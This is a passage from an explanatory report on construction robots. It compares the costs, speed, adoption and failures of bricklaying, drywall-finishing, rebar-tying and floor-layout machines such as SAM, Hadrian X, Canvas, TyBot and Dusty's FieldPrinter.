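In 2015 Construction Robotics hoped to sell three SAMs that year. Demaitre and Cook both give the price as $650,000, while IBTimes UK's *Bricklaying robot SAM works four times faster* gives $500,000. By 2017 the price had fallen to $425,000, and the company had built ten SAMs, sold five and rented out the rest. Still only 11 existed at the time of the Las Vegas contest in early 2018. In *SAM100* (2017), a case study from the business school IMD, students diagnose what might be holding back the robot's sales.

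It isn't clear whether contractors can still buy SAM. IronPros, an equipment directory, lists it and describes it as having raised productivity on site for nearly ten years, wording that must date from around 2024 or 2025. But Construction Robotics' *Product Catalog* names only the company's other machine, the MULE.

The MULE is a small crane-like arm that takes the weight of a heavy block while a mason guides it into place. According to Fortune (2019), it can lift up to 135 pounds, and Construction Robotics planned to sell it for $65,000 to $70,000, about a sixth of SAM's price. It doesn't measure, spread mortar or make decisions. In its own cost example, the company assumes that a MULE raises a mason's output from 100 blocks a day to 120. Potter's impression is that the company has done far better with the MULE than with SAM, its attempt to automate the mason's work. By 2019 the company's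 machines had worked on 165 sites in three countries, though Fortune doesn't report how many of those sites had a SAM.

### Hadrian X: a house in a day

Mark Pivac, an engineer in Perth, Australia, took the opposite approach with Hadrian, designing the machine first and expecting the building site to fit it. By 2015 he had been developing Hadrian for about ten years. His company, Fastbrick Robotics, later became FBR.

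Hadrian X is a truck-mounted machine that carries blocks along the inside of a long boom. At the far end, it coats each block with adhesive and an arm sets it in the wall. Using adhesive avoids the mortar that defeated researchers in the 1990s and the joints that masons had to clean up behind SAM. The boom can reach over a whole house, so the machine can build corners and needs no scaffold. But a boom that long sways with the wind and with its own movements. FBR's Dynamic Stabilisation Technology tracks the sway and cancels it out at the tip while the arm places blocks. It is the company's main invention, and everything FBR has developed since relies on it.

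In 2015 FBR said its Hadrian robot could lay 1,000 bricks an hour and build 150 houses a year. RIBA Journal later reported an average of 174 blocks an hour, which it equated to 800 ordinary bricks because the blocks are much bigger. In October 2025 FBR's newest machine laid more than 285 blocks an hour in a test. With extra-large blocks it built about 36 square metres of wall an hour, and it finished the test structure in an hour and 21 minutes. These are the company's own results from a staged test, but they suggest that Hadrian came close to the speed FBR promised.

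The Hadrian X has also built walls for real houses. In July 2024 one arrived in Florida for a demonstration to CRH Ventures, the investment arm of CRH, one of the world's largest suppliers of building materials. That December, FBR announced that the robot had built the outside walls of nine homes, that each had met the building code, and that the walls of one had taken a single shift with three people on site. In February 2025 it finished the walls of a tenth, for the large American housebuilder PulteGroup.

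CRH then had 45 days to take up an option on a joint venture that would have had the exclusive right to sell Hadrian's walls in the United States. The option period ended on 17 February 2025 without a deal. FBR's filings don't give CRH's reasons, but the dates of its announcements offer one clue. FBR's *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2025) lists the first home as complete on 10 September 2024 and the ninth on 2 December, or about one every ten days. At that pace the machine would build about 35 houses a year, even though it had shown it could build one in a day. FBR had no need to hurry during a demonstration, so this doesn't prove that Hadrian was slow to move or set up. But CRH saw a machine that could lay blocks very fast and laid none on most days.

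FBR ran short of money soon afterwards. It received about A$1.5 million in fees from CRH in that financial year and spent A$2.3 million on the American deployment alone. It first reported a loss of A$29.0 million for the year to June 2025. A later version of the accounts raised that to A$83.0 million, mainly because the company wrote off its development work and most of the value of its Hadrian machines. FBR's *Appendix 4D Half year report* warned in February 2026 of serious doubt about whether the company could keep operating, and disclosed a one-month loan at 2.5 percent interest a week.

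By June 2026, FBR had accumulated losses of A$204.0 million and had A$27,814 in cash, according to its *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2026). Its revenue for the year was A$551,558, none of it from laying blocks. Of that, A$528,661 came from selling trucks it had bought to carry Hadrian machines in America, and the rest came from a shipbuilding project for Samsung Heavy Industries. A builder in New South Wales made a non-binding agreement in 2025 to buy a Hadrian for A$7.8 million, but it had not led to a sale a year later.

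FBR still plans paid jobs for Hadrian in Western Australia and Victoria, and has added a saw so that the machine can cut its own blocks. But its newer products are for other industries. Mantis is a welding robot with an eight-metre reach. Its first customer has placed a conditional order worth A$990,000 and wants it for building barges. Firehawk lays heat-resistant bricks inside the ladles that hold molten metal in steel mills. It is still a bricklaying robot, but a mill relines the same kind of vessel again and again, so nobody has to drive the machine to a new site after each wall.

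### Monumental's small robots

Monumental is the current test of whether bricklaying robots can spread. Salar al Khafaji and Sebastiaan Visser founded the company in Amsterdam in 2021 in response to a shortage of builders. According to Fortune (2024), the Netherlands needs 100,000 new homes a year but has only enough builders for 60,000.

Monumental uses several small machines instead of one big one. *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction* (Wessling, 2026) describes a team of three. Pisa has two small crane arms, one that lays bricks and one that squeezes out mortar. Petra brings it bricks and Panama brings it mortar. Unlike Hadrian, the robots use mortar, and unlike SAM, they drive around the site on their own wheels. *Robot bricklayers set for UK trial amid labour shortages* (Scottish Construction Now) puts their pace at about 500 bricks in an eight-hour shift,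 roughly what a mason lays. The company hopes to gain by putting several robots on a site at once. They reportedly cost only about $25,000 each to build.

The bigger change is in the terms of business. Construction Enquirer's *Robot brickies a step closer to working on sites* (2024) explains that contractors hire Monumental as a subcontractor, as they would any bricklaying firm. They don't buy a machine or learn to run one. They pay for finished wall, by the square metre or by the brick, and Bricks & Bytes' *The Bricklaying Robot That Raised $32M and Built 100 Houses* notes that Monumental carries all the operating risk, including the risk of breakdowns.

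Monumental has progressed quickly by the standards of this field. It finished its first large wall, a 15-metre façade on an office and warehouse, in 2023. By July 2026, the company says, it had laid the brickwork of more than 100 homes in the Netherlands and Britain, nearly half of them in the previous three months. Scottish Construction Now's *And finally… brick by brick* also lists a school, a community centre, a hotel and some canal walls. Investors led by Khosla Ventures put in another $32 million that month, and Monumental is preparing to start work in the United States.

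A rough estimate suggests that Monumental's robots are still far from busy. IO+'s *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* reports a fleet of more than 150. If a third of them lay bricks and each lays 500 a day, together they could lay 25,000 a day. A small house with 100 square metres of brickwork takes about 6,000 bricks, so fifty houses would take them about 12 of the roughly 65 working days in three months. The estimate could be well off, because many of the robots may be new and Monumental builds other things besides houses. But if it's anywhere near right, either most of the fleet stood idle or the robots lay far fewer than 500 bricks on a normal day.

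Monumental hasn't published its costs or how many customers have returned, so outsiders can't tell whether its business is succeeding or investors are funding it while it learns. Al Khafaji told Wessling that robotic construction is generally still at the stage of small pilots.

### Technical, commercial and organisational failures

Some of the problems were technical. Bottum's review of *SAM* lists trials from Wyoming to Nashville that went wrong because of poor Wi-Fi, curved bricks and bad weather. Problems like these can be fixed, some of them quickly. Weeks before one of its early jobs, Monumental found out that the bricks would be pitch black. Its vision software had been trained mostly on red bricks and couldn't recognise them, so the engineers collected new images and retrained it. Corners and openings have been harder. SAM was never able to build them, which left the slowest parts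 of the wall to the masons and kept the robot off any building with a lot of windows.

But SAM's output rose about twentyfold between 2013 and 2017, and sales still stopped at about five. That is hard to explain if speed was the main obstacle. Most of the remaining trouble was commercial. In the 1990s, as Warszawski and Navon estimated, a building robot needed 1,500 to 2,000 hours of work a year to compete with people. At 200 to 250 bricks an hour, the 60,000 bricks in Reno gave SAM 240 to 300 hours of laying. A masonry firm would need five to eight buildings like that every year, with long plain walls and one after another, to keep the machine busy. Few firms have that much suitable work, and fewer would bet $425,000 on getting it. Hoar's manager said he would use SAM again if he had "the right project". (Whether the sums ever work out is a question for all construction robots, and a later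 section takes it up.)

SAM's commercial trouble had a technical cause, since it couldn't do corners and windows and so had far fewer walls to work on. Hadrian could do corners but still hasn't found a buyer. Putting up the walls in a day also doesn't shorten the waits between the other trades. In 2015 Podkaminer, who worked for a competitor, made the related criticism that the architect, the contractors and the building inspector all have to arrange their work around a machine like Hadrian.

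Some failures came from how sites are run, and Potter takes two examples from Waldman's book. On one job, the wall lacked the bracing to support SAM's platform, which was heavier than the ones the contractor normally used, and the whole project slowed down. On another, the masons changed the size of the bricks without warning, and the engineers had to redo the map. Many masons didn't want the machine there, and one talked about pushing it off the scaffold. Construction Robotics also found that it had put too many people on the platform, and it worked faster with fewer.

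Monumental avoids some of these problems by working as a subcontractor, because its own staff run the robots and nobody else has to change how they work. But it still depends on others. Al Khafaji told Wessling that it doesn't matter how good the robots are if the bricks don't arrive.

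## How have drywall and rebar-tying robots fared?

Robots have done better at finishing drywall and tying rebar than at laying bricks. Some contractors now use these machines on project after project, which few did with SAM and nobody has yet done with Hadrian. This is partly because the makers left the hardest steps to people. A drywall robot starts after a crew has hung the boards, and a rebar-tying robot starts after a crew has laid out the steel.

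### What finishing a wall involves

A drywall board is a sheet of gypsum plaster between two layers of paper. Installers cut each board to fit around doors, switches and pipes, lift it into place and screw it to the frame. A board can weigh 50 to 60 pounds and usually takes two skilled people to install, according to the trade magazine ENR.

Finishers then spread joint compound, a wet paste called mud, along every seam and press paper tape into it to keep the joint from cracking. Once that dries, they cover the tape with a second, wider coat and usually a third, and fill the dents over the screws. Then they sand everything smooth. Sanding by hand can put ten times as much dust in the air as American workplace rules allow.

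The trade grades drywall finish from Level 0 to Level 5. Most painted walls get Level 4, which means taped joints covered with two more coats of joint compound. Level 5 adds a thin coat over the whole wall, for places where strong light would show the seams.

Much of the time it takes to finish drywall is drying time. Each coat takes hours, and longer in damp air, so finishers may return to the same wall for several days and do a little work each time.

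### Canvas

Canvas, a San Francisco company founded in 2017, found a way to skip most of the drying. Its robot is an arm on a scissor lift. Laser scanners measure the wall in front of the arm, so the robot needs no digital model and can work on a wall that isn't quite where the drawing shows it.

Canvas's chief executive explained in the trade magazine Walls & Ceilings that the robot sprays on all the compound in one coat on the first day and sands it on the second, after it dries. He put the time saving at about 60 percent. Most of that probably comes from drying the compound only once, not from the speed of the arm.

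The contractor Swinerton claims in *Drywall finishing robot saves time, prevents injuries* that the robot shortens a seven-day job to two days, a saving of 71 percent. But the figures that Canvas and its customers supplied for a 10,000-square-metre project imply that the robot halves the schedule and cuts the cost by only 8 percent. Canvas sent five to seven drywall workers to a job along with one or two robots, while an ordinary crew had about five workers. So the crew didn't shrink, and the labour saving came from finishing sooner. The single thick coat also wasted about one and a half times as much compound as the usual method.

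The robot takes over the spraying and sanding, and an operator has to attend to it for roughly 30 percent of its running time. It is less clear whether the robot also does the taping, because Swinerton lists taping among its jobs but the chief executive described only spraying and sanding.

All these figures come from companies that sold the robot or had invested effort in using it. Still, Swinerton's list of projects is good evidence of repeat use. It includes a terminal at San Francisco International Airport, an eye-care centre at the University of California, San Francisco, a civic centre, and the office towers beside the Golden State Warriors' arena. Cynthia Brosque, who teaches a course on construction robotics at Stanford, told Sukel (2025) that Canvas was one of the robots that have been "really successful". Canvas hasn't published how many machines it built.

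### Union finishers and a new owner

Canvas first worked as a subcontractor, as Monumental does now. In the San Francisco area it employed members of District Council 16, the local arm of the painters' union, which also represents drywall finishers. District Council 16's *Northern California Drywall Finishers Master Agreement* (2022), a contract with an employers' association, governs matters such as hiring and overtime through June 2026. Because union finishers ran the robot, Canvas avoided a fight over who would run it.

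In 2022 Canvas switched to leasing machines long-term to drywall contractors, starting with Daley's and NGi. In its announcement, Canvas (2022) promised them priority for new machines and presented the robot as a tool for trained union workers. Two finishers told Walls & Ceilings that they had been very sceptical on the first day of training, and one had come only because Daley's told him to. Their trainer compared the robot to a spray rig and said anyone could operate it.

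On 5 January 2026 JLG, a maker of lifting platforms owned by the American manufacturer Oshkosh, announced that it had bought Canvas for an undisclosed price. ENR's *JLG Acquire Canvas, Maker of Drywall-finishing Robotics Platform* reports that the Canvas team will join JLG and stay in San Francisco. JLG's Shashank Bhatia told the magazine that the companies had been talking since 2017, but that Canvas's early plan to work as a contractor hadn't suited JLG. He became interested when he saw the 1200CX, a smaller second version of the robot, which JLG could fit into its own range of lifts.

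Without a sale price, it is hard to tell whether Canvas sold because it was doing well or because it couldn't grow alone. The new owner could make the robot easier to rent, though, and renting was a problem for Japan's early robots. Rental firms already stock JLG's lifts, and a robot that attaches to a familiar lift would be easier to add than a new kind of machine. Heavy Equipment Guide reported that JLG showed the Canvas robot at a 2026 trade show.

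### Okibo and Origin

Okibo, an Israeli company that started in 2018, sells a wheeled robot that sands, paints and finishes walls to Level 4. Okibo's presentation *Autonomous Wall Painting and Drywall Finishing Robots* (2025) claims over 1.5 million square feet of work on real projects. One pharmaceutical building by the contractor DPR had about 64,000 square feet of drywall to finish, so Okibo's total over seven years equals only about 23 such buildings.

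Okibo's best evidence of adoption came in March 2026, when Performance Contracting Inc. (PCI), one of the largest wall and ceiling contractors in the United States, ordered more of its robots after a year of pilots, according to Walls & Ceilings' *Okibo and PCI Scale Construction Tech with New Robot Fleet* (2026). The order counts as repeat use because PCI had already tried the machine and knew its faults. The announcement doesn't give the number of robots. PCI wants them partly for data centres, whose walls are often very high. The newest model reaches 24 feet and, like Canvas's robot, scans the room itself, without a building model or Wi-Fi.

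Okibo has since added a high-capacity sprayer, which was used on a large commercial building in Jacksonville, Florida, according to Robotics 24/7's *Okibo announces general availability of robotic BLASTER technology for construction industry*. The company claims a fivefold gain in productivity for painting and priming, which don't involve the repeated coats and sanding of drywall finishing.

Origin, another San Francisco company, launched publicly in October 2026 with $20 million from investors. Its robot fits through a standard door, reaches 14 feet, and applies compound, sands and primes. *This Robot Finishes Drywall 3X Faster Than Humans* (Koetsier 2026) reports the company's claims that the robot works three times as fast as a human crew and that customers who rent it save 20 percent on labour. If the robot did the whole job at three times the speed with the same number of people, labour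 would fall by two thirds. The rest of the gain presumably goes on the rent, the operator and the parts of the job that people still do by hand.

Origin's robot is still in pilots, including two with some of the largest American drywall finishing firms, according to Evertiq's *US startup Origin raises $20M to build robots for construction* (2026). Vivin Hegde, an Origin investor, told the outlet that too many construction robots do well in a lab and then fail "within a week on a live job site". He argued that Origin is different, but the pilots haven't yet shown this.

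### Hanging the boards

None of these companies hangs drywall with a robot. Origin plans to add hanging and taping next year. Researchers have been trying for longer. The best-known attempt is HRP-5P, a humanoid robot that Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) showed in 2018.

HRP-5P is 182 cm tall and weighs 101 kg. AIST's *Development of a Humanoid Robot Prototype, HRP-5P, Capable of Heavy Labor* (2018) describes how it installed a board at a mock house site. The robot maps its surroundings and walks to a workbench with a stack of boards. It leans on the bench, slides the top board out and lifts it. The board blocks its cameras while it carries it, so the robot steers by the map it made earlier and corrects its steps if its feet slip. It stands the board against the wall and picks up a screwdriver, which it finds using a printed marker. Then it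 steadies itself by gripping a strip of the wall frame with one hand and drives the screws with the other.

AIST's drywall robot is impressive, but it worked under favorable conditions. The board weighed about 11 kg, less than half the weight of the American boards ENR describes, and the tool had a marker on it. When an error stopped the automatic sequence, an operator could take over and run the steps manually. The robot couldn't match the speed of human workers, according to The B1M's *This Robot Can Install Drywall*, and AIST presented it as a research platform.

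Eight years later, hanging drywall is still at the research stage. The European project ShieldBot is developing a two-armed machine that would lift, fix and insulate wall panels, according to its *Solutions for a Variety of Buildings* (2026). Shimizu is testing a humanoid robot at the Tokyo site of what will be Japan's tallest building, but Quirke (2026) reports in *Japan’s Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site* that it walks a pre-set route at one metre a second and inspects the site with a camera. Shimizu says its robots will learn to paint from human workers.

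### Tying steel

To reinforce a bridge deck, ironworkers lay steel bars lengthwise and crosswise to make a grid, or mat. Many decks have an upper and a lower mat. The workers then bend down and twist wire around every crossing or every other crossing, as the engineer specifies.

Rebar ties keep the bars from moving while people walk on them and pour concrete over them, and they do very little once the concrete has set. So a slightly ugly tie doesn't matter, unlike a crooked brick, and if a machine misses a crossing, someone can tie it by hand.

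Stephen Muck, who runs the Pennsylvania bridge builder Brayman Construction, had trouble finding people for this work. In 2017 he and Jeremy Searock, a roboticist from Carnegie Mellon University, founded Advanced Construction Robotics (ACR) to automate it. Their robot, TyBot, is a gantry, a frame that spans the deck, with an arm hanging from it.

PennDOT, Pennsylvania's transportation department, observed ACR's rebar-tying robot in June 2020 on a bridge in Cumberland County. Its gantry rides on the same rails the contractor uses to place the concrete. A camera finds where two bars cross, the machine moves over the crossing, and an arm ties it with wire. A technician follows and marks any missed crossings with paint, and someone then ties them by hand. ACR's representative put the success rate at 98 to 99 percent, which would leave 400 to 800 of the bridge's roughly 40,000 crossings for workers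 to tie.

Crews still carry the bars, lay them out and tie enough of them to hold the mat together before the tying robot starts. ACR has a second robot, IronBOT, that lifts and places bars. Construction Dive reported that IronBOT's first job, on a Florida bridge in 2023, took seven days, half the original estimate.

### How fast is TyBot?

The usual figure for TyBot is 1,000 to 1,200 ties an hour. Its first trial, on the Freedom Road bridge in 2017, was slower, with over 24,000 ties at 5.5 seconds each, or about 650 an hour, according to ENR's *Rebar-Tying Robot Debuts on Pennsylvania Bridge*. By 2022 it could keep up the higher speed for a whole shift. Global Construction Review (2022) reported that it made 11,044 ties in one day in Clearwater, Florida, at an average of over 1,100 an hour.

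Sources agree less on how many workers that equals. ACR's representative told PennDOT six to eight, while The Robot Report says ten. Construction Dive estimates that one person makes 150 to 250 ties an hour, which implies four to seven workers. The state agencies confirm that the machine worked on their bridges, but the speeds they quote seem to come from the maker.

TyBot's makers also give an example of how slow the work was by hand. Muck said that when Brayman built the Hulton Bridge near Pittsburgh in 2015, up to ten workers spent 7,400 hours laying its rebar and tying just over two million joints. Construction Management repeats the figures, but comparing them with jobs that TyBot did suggests an error.

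| Bridge | Ties | Deck area in square feet | Ties per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulton, Pennsylvania, by hand, 2015 | 2,000,000 | 113,000 | 17.7 |
| Freedom Road, Pennsylvania, TyBot, 2017 | over 24,000 | over 5,000 | about 4.8 |
| SH 302, Texas, TyBot, 2022 | 101,564 | 69,200 | 1.5 |
| Columbia County, Wisconsin, TyBot, 2023 | 17,823 | 7,775 | 2.3 |

(The Texas figures are from KHL's *Autonomous robot used on US highway project* and the Wisconsin ones from Construction Dive.)

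A deck with two mats and a bar every six inches has about eight crossings per square foot, so two million ties is probably at least double the real number. That count would also mean that each Hulton worker made 270 ties an hour while also placing the bars, which is faster than the top rate Construction Dive gives for tying alone. The 7,400 hours may be right, but they don't measure how fast people tie.

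### What it saves on a whole bridge

The best comparison of robotic and manual tying comes from the Koppel Bridge in Beaver County, Pennsylvania, in 2019. Brayman did the rebar work by hand on two of the four spans, used TyBot for the tying on the other two, and recorded the hours. ForConstructionPros reports that the robot cut both working hours and duration by 34 percent, compared with the 20 percent Brayman had expected.

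Comparing two halves of one bridge is fair in most respects, but Muck owned the contractor and co-founded the robot's maker, so he had an interest in a good result. The hand-tied spans also came first, so the crew had already practised on half of the bridge before TyBot arrived. With the robot on site, managers planned the work in more detail and the crew hurried to stay ahead of it. Those are real benefits of using a robot, but better planning alone might have achieved some of them.

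An investors' report gives a much bigger saving on large mats, with tying cut from 12 days to between four and six. Koppel's result would cut 12 days to about eight. The two figures may not be comparable, because Koppel's seems to include placing the bars while the investors' covers only tying. The schedule depends on the whole job, so if tying takes half of a steel crew's time, even a robot that tied instantly couldn't save more than half. ACR itself is more cautious than the investors, claiming savings of at least 25 percent for TyBot alone and up to 50 percent when IronBOT also places the bars.

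### How many are at work?

ACR reports how many ties and projects it has completed, but not how many machines it has built. Construction Dive reported that by spring 2023 TyBot had made 3.5 million ties on more than 40 jobs in 12 states. At 1,100 ties an hour, that is about 3,200 hours of tying in the five years since its 2018 launch, or roughly 640 hours a year for all TyBots combined. That is less than half the annual hours Warszawski and Navon thought a single robot needed. Set-up and waiting would add to TyBot's hours, but it's hard to see how the company could have kept more than a machine or two busy.

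The pace has picked up since then. Equipment World's *TyBot 3.0* (2024) put the total at over 65 projects by September 2024, which suggests about 19 new projects a year, up from eight. That is still tiny in a country with more than 600,000 road bridges. Until 2024 contractors could only hire TyBot as a service, but now they can also buy one for $425,500, or $455,500 for a version that spans up to 117 feet. Construction Robotics charged about the same for SAM in 2017.

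There is some repeat use. Shelby Erectors, a Florida firm that installs bridge rebar, had already used TyBot for more than 275,000 ties on the Gateway Expressway before the record day in Clearwater, and later became the first to use IronBOT. Its vice president, Jack Nix, told The Robot Report that he could finish more bridges a year with the same staff and that his profit rose even after paying the lease. Public agencies have also warmed to it. Texas first used TyBot in May 2022 on two overpasses near Odessa, and Lindner (2024), in *Next gen innovation*, quotes a state official who liked that one worker could stand upright with a joystick instead of a whole crew bending over. (A joystick also suggests that the robot wasn't as autonomous there as ACR's description of it.)

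### Cheaper ways to do the same job

TyBot's advertised advantage is over a worker with pliers, but many ironworkers now use a battery-powered tying gun, which wraps, twists and cuts the wire at each crossing in about a second. A gun costs a few thousand dollars, so one TyBot costs roughly as much as a hundred guns. A long handle lets the worker stand while tying, which reduces the robot's health advantage. If a gun only doubled a worker's speed, to between 300 and 500 ties an hour, TyBot would equal two to four workers instead of four to seven.

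The gun also works on walls, columns and awkward corners, because the worker finds each tying point and aims. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Perception and Equivariant Diffusion for Robust Multi-Node Rebar Tying*, built their robot by mounting a tying gun on an arm, so their contribution is almost entirely in automating the finding and aiming.

Prefabrication is the other rival. A factory can assemble a mat or a cage (the three-dimensional frame of bars inside a column or beam) at a comfortable height and out of the rain, and a crane lowers it into place. The pieces must fit on a truck, and crews still have to join them on site. Factories can also automate the tying. Mahtab Heydari's University of Georgia thesis compared ways to do this at a plant that makes precast concrete floor and roof units. TyBot has less to tie when more of a bridge arrives from a factory with its steel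 already inside.

Drywall robots have similar competition. Finishers can already spray compound with a pump and hose, lay tape and mud together with a mechanical taper, and sand with a powered disc that collects its own dust. These tools cost far less than a robot and fit in any room. But a worker still has to hold them, and needs a lift or scaffold to reach the top of a 24-foot wall. Canvas's single coat is harder to match with these tools, because the finisher would have to apply an even coat of the right thickness by hand.

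### Long decks and small rooms

Most bridge decks are flat, open and made of a repeating grid, and their rails let TyBot travel the length of the deck without working out a route. Two workers and a crane operator can assemble it in up to four hours, according to Global Construction Review's report on the Gateway project, though ACR now says two hours. Tying a deck with 40,000 crossings takes about 40 hours, so the set-up adds little. A small slab with 2,000 crossings would take two hours to tie, as long as ACR's figure for the set-up.

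A gantry also never touches the steel. Wang and colleagues point out that crawling robots tend to push loose bars out of place as they drive over the mat, but that gantry machines have trouble with irregular or crowded steel. Newer research robots can handle messier arrangements. *OpenTie* (2025) describes one that ties bars it wasn't trained on and succeeded around 90 percent of the time in physical tests. That is good for research, but on a bridge with 40,000 crossings it would leave about 4,000 for people to fix, five to ten times as many as TyBot.

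Moving around is the main problem for robots inside a building. A small bedroom has about 350 square feet of wall, interrupted by a door, a window and four corners, and the robot has to get through the doorway and set up before it can start. One wall of a large data hall, 200 feet long and 24 feet high, has 4,800 square feet in a single stretch, and people would need lifts to work on most of it. This probably explains why Canvas has worked in an airport terminal and office towers, and why PCI is sending Okibo's robots to data centres. Origin says its machine can handle corners, pillars and the boxed-in edges of ceilings. If it works well on real jobs, it could be used in many more buildings.

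The same data centre can suit one robot and not another, as Implenia's project in Switzerland showed. Its 18,000 cubic metres of concrete slab contained plenty of steel to tie, but a building has no rails for placing concrete. TyBot would have needed temporary ones, and columns would have blocked its gantry. It would have taken over about a third of the bending work there, compared with 72 percent on a bridge in Louisiana. ACR now offers version 3.0 with other ways to travel, which could remove the need for rails, but columns would still be in the way.

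## Why did survey and layout robots spread first?

Drywall and rebar robots won repeat customers partly by leaving the hardest steps to people. Survey and layout robots leave all of the building work to people, and contractors use them more than any other kind. In BuiltWorlds' 2026 survey, 45 percent of respondents used robots for layout and 35 percent for as-built scanning or documentation. No other use rose above 6 percent. The percentages suggest a sample of only 31 firms, which would mean that 14 used robots for layout, 11 for scanning or documentation, and at most two for any other single use. In a sample that small, layout's lead over scanning could be chance, but the lead of both over every other use probably isn't.

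The surveyed firms had most often adopted products from Boston Dynamics, which makes the walking robot Spot, and most often piloted products from Dusty Robotics, which makes floor printers. They rated FieldAI, whose navigation software runs on robots such as Spot, highest. These rankings may differ elsewhere, since painting robots are among the most common types in Singapore.

### Drones, walking scanners and floor printers

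A survey drone flies back and forth over a site and takes overlapping photographs. Software finds the same features in several photographs, works out where the camera was for each photograph, and calculates each feature's position from the change in viewing angle. This produces a 3D model of the ground. Engineers can subtract last month's model from this month's to see how much earth the crew has moved, or compare the current model with the plan to check progress.

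Spot does a similar job indoors. It walks on four legs, climbs stairs, and carries cameras or a laser scanner, which measures the distance to millions of points on the surfaces around it. After an operator leads it along a route once, it can repeat the route alone, so each week's record shows the same places from the same positions. Software joins the measurements into a point cloud, which engineers lay over the BIM to find a misplaced pipe or an unbuilt wall. *A Robotic Cyber-Physical System for Automated Reality Capture and Visualization* (2024) describes a research system in which the BIM also helps the robot find its way, and the user sets the robot's goals in a 3D view of the building.

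A robot's recorded route is less useful once somebody blocks the corridor. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* (2026) acknowledges that changing sites have long been hard for traditionally programmed robots. The company announced a partnership with FieldAI, whose software is meant to let robots explore unmapped places. Stanton's *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites* (2026) reports that the British contractor McLaren has since tested the combination on several sites, including a university building in London. McLaren now plans to use it for site images, point clouds, comparisons with the model and safety patrols.

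A floor printer is a small wheeled machine with a print head. According to Diesel Progress' *FieldPrinter autonomous robot automates jobsite layout*, Dusty's FieldPrinter needs a digital drawing and a file of control points, which are marks on the site whose exact positions a surveyor has already measured. It prints on any flat surface, including concrete, plywood and asphalt. An instrument on a tripod measures the control points and then tracks the robot as it drives, so the robot doesn't have to work out its position from the cluttered room around it.

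Tripod instruments of this kind, called total stations, were already used for layout, but a trained operator still has to mark the points one at a time, according to Dusty Robotics' *Automated Layout vs. Robotic Total Station*. The printer draws and labels whole walls, door swings and pipe openings. A survey crew or the general contractor's surveyor usually still sets the control points, which takes about a day per floor.

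Indoor layout demands precision that many robots can't reach. *A Novel Camera-to-Robot Calibration Method for Vision-Based Floor Measurements* (2026) reviews earlier floor-marking systems. One missed by 28 mm on average, and another was accurate to 10 to 15 mm. Dusty claims accuracy to a sixteenth of an inch, or 1.6 mm. *Aerial Layouting* (2026) describes a special tool for drones that mark ceilings, because ordinary drones are accurate only to within centimetres. Outdoor stakes can tolerate more error. The contractor on a swimming complex in Copenhagen needed accuracy of only about 15 mm from a wheeled robot that finds its position by satellite. An estimate for that project put the time to mark 600 points at 5.5 hours with the robot, compared with 57 by hand.

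### How fast is robotic layout?

The most independent test is also the smallest. *Assessment of Traditional and Robotic Approaches to Interior Construction Layout* (Caputo, Ammar and Johnson, 2024) compared HP's SitePrint robot with manual layout at Virginia Tech, in three trials of each. The test covered only 9.17 square metres, about the size of a small bedroom, in a controlled room rather than on a building site.

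The robot took just over 39 minutes, compared with 35 by hand. It printed faster than the workers could mark, but its set-up took 15 and a half minutes, nearly twice as long as theirs. If set-up time stays fixed and the rest grows in proportion to floor area, the robot would match the manual time at about 20 square metres. It may already have saved labour in the small room, because the manual method took two workers and one person can run the robot.

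Its accuracy was less impressive. When Caputo and her colleagues laid one print over another, the lines were up to 6.35 mm (a quarter of an inch) apart. That is the maximum error they allowed the workers and four times the error Dusty claims for its own machine.

The fullest measurements from a real building come from an eight-storey medical office in Los Angeles, built by DPR. Dusty Robotics' *How Many Labor Hours Does Construction Layout Take?* (2026) summarises the peer-reviewed case study, to which both companies contributed data. Layout for four trades took 824 labour hours with the robot, about two thirds less than the estimated 2,500 by hand. The 2,500 comes from a model based on contractors' estimates, because nobody laid out the same building by hand.

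The number of working days fell much less, from 97 to 79, or 18 percent. The printer worked for six hours or more on only 48 percent of the days it operated, because of weather, conflicting work and waits for other trades. Most of the labour saving came from using one operator instead of a pair of workers from each trade. If the printer had printed only the drywall lines, the saving would have been 56 percent.

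Average speeds on real jobs are far below the advertised ones, as the area covered per day shows.

| Floor | Square feet per day | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital extension in Huntsville, Alabama | 4,000 | General contractor |
| Medical office in Los Angeles | about 4,400 | Case study |
| One data-centre room | 15,000 | Dusty Robotics |
| Typical range in an investors' report | 40,000 to 70,000 | Bricks & Bytes |

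(The first two figures divide the floor area by the working days, and the Los Angeles days include waiting.)

Some of the variation is real, because a hospital floor has many more walls, pipes and outlets to mark than a data hall. The top range, which Bricks & Bytes' *Why Most Robotics Pilots Die on the Jobsite* (2026) takes from a report by Zacua Ventures, Hilti Ventures and 94 Ventures, looks like a best case. Even so, the printer on the Huntsville job marked 20,000 square feet for every trade in five days instead of the usual five weeks, according to Robins & Morton's *Five Ways Dusty Robotics Transforms Layout Processes*.

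Dusty has also worked on many more buildings than the robots in the previous sections. Dusty Robotics' *The Construction Robot That Prints Your Model on the Floor* claims over 300 million square feet in more than 1,000 buildings, while TyBot had done about 65 projects by late 2024. Dusty's total doesn't separate trials from repeat use, but some contractors have used it repeatedly. The drywall contractor PCI, which also ordered Okibo's robots, had used Dusty on several jobs before a general contractor in Seattle asked PCI to print the layout for all trades.

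### How they go wrong

A floor printer copies whatever is in its file, so if the architect has moved a wall since the file was made, the robot will print the old wall to within a sixteenth of an inch. Bricks & Bytes warns that printing the wrong thing accurately "is worse than printing nothing", and says contractors need a coordinated model that nobody changes after a set date and a manager with the authority to enforce this. Crews using tape measures also work from old drawings, but a crew that knows the building may notice something odd.

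If the control points are off, the robot can also print a correct drawing in the wrong place, with the whole floor's layout shifted. To catch this, the FieldPrinter's software compares the measured control points with the modelled ones before printing starts, according to Dusty Robotics' *Beyond GPS Construction Layout*. The robot can also lose its position partway through, for instance when a stack of boards comes between it and the instrument on the tripod, and then it has to wait until the instrument finds it again.

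Ordinary site conditions also limit where and when the robots can work. In Los Angeles, stored materials and other work kept the robot off about 1 percent of each floor, and the trades marked those areas by hand. The Huntsville crew couldn't use theirs in high wind, and had to bring it indoors to warm up when the temperature fell to 18 degrees Fahrenheit.

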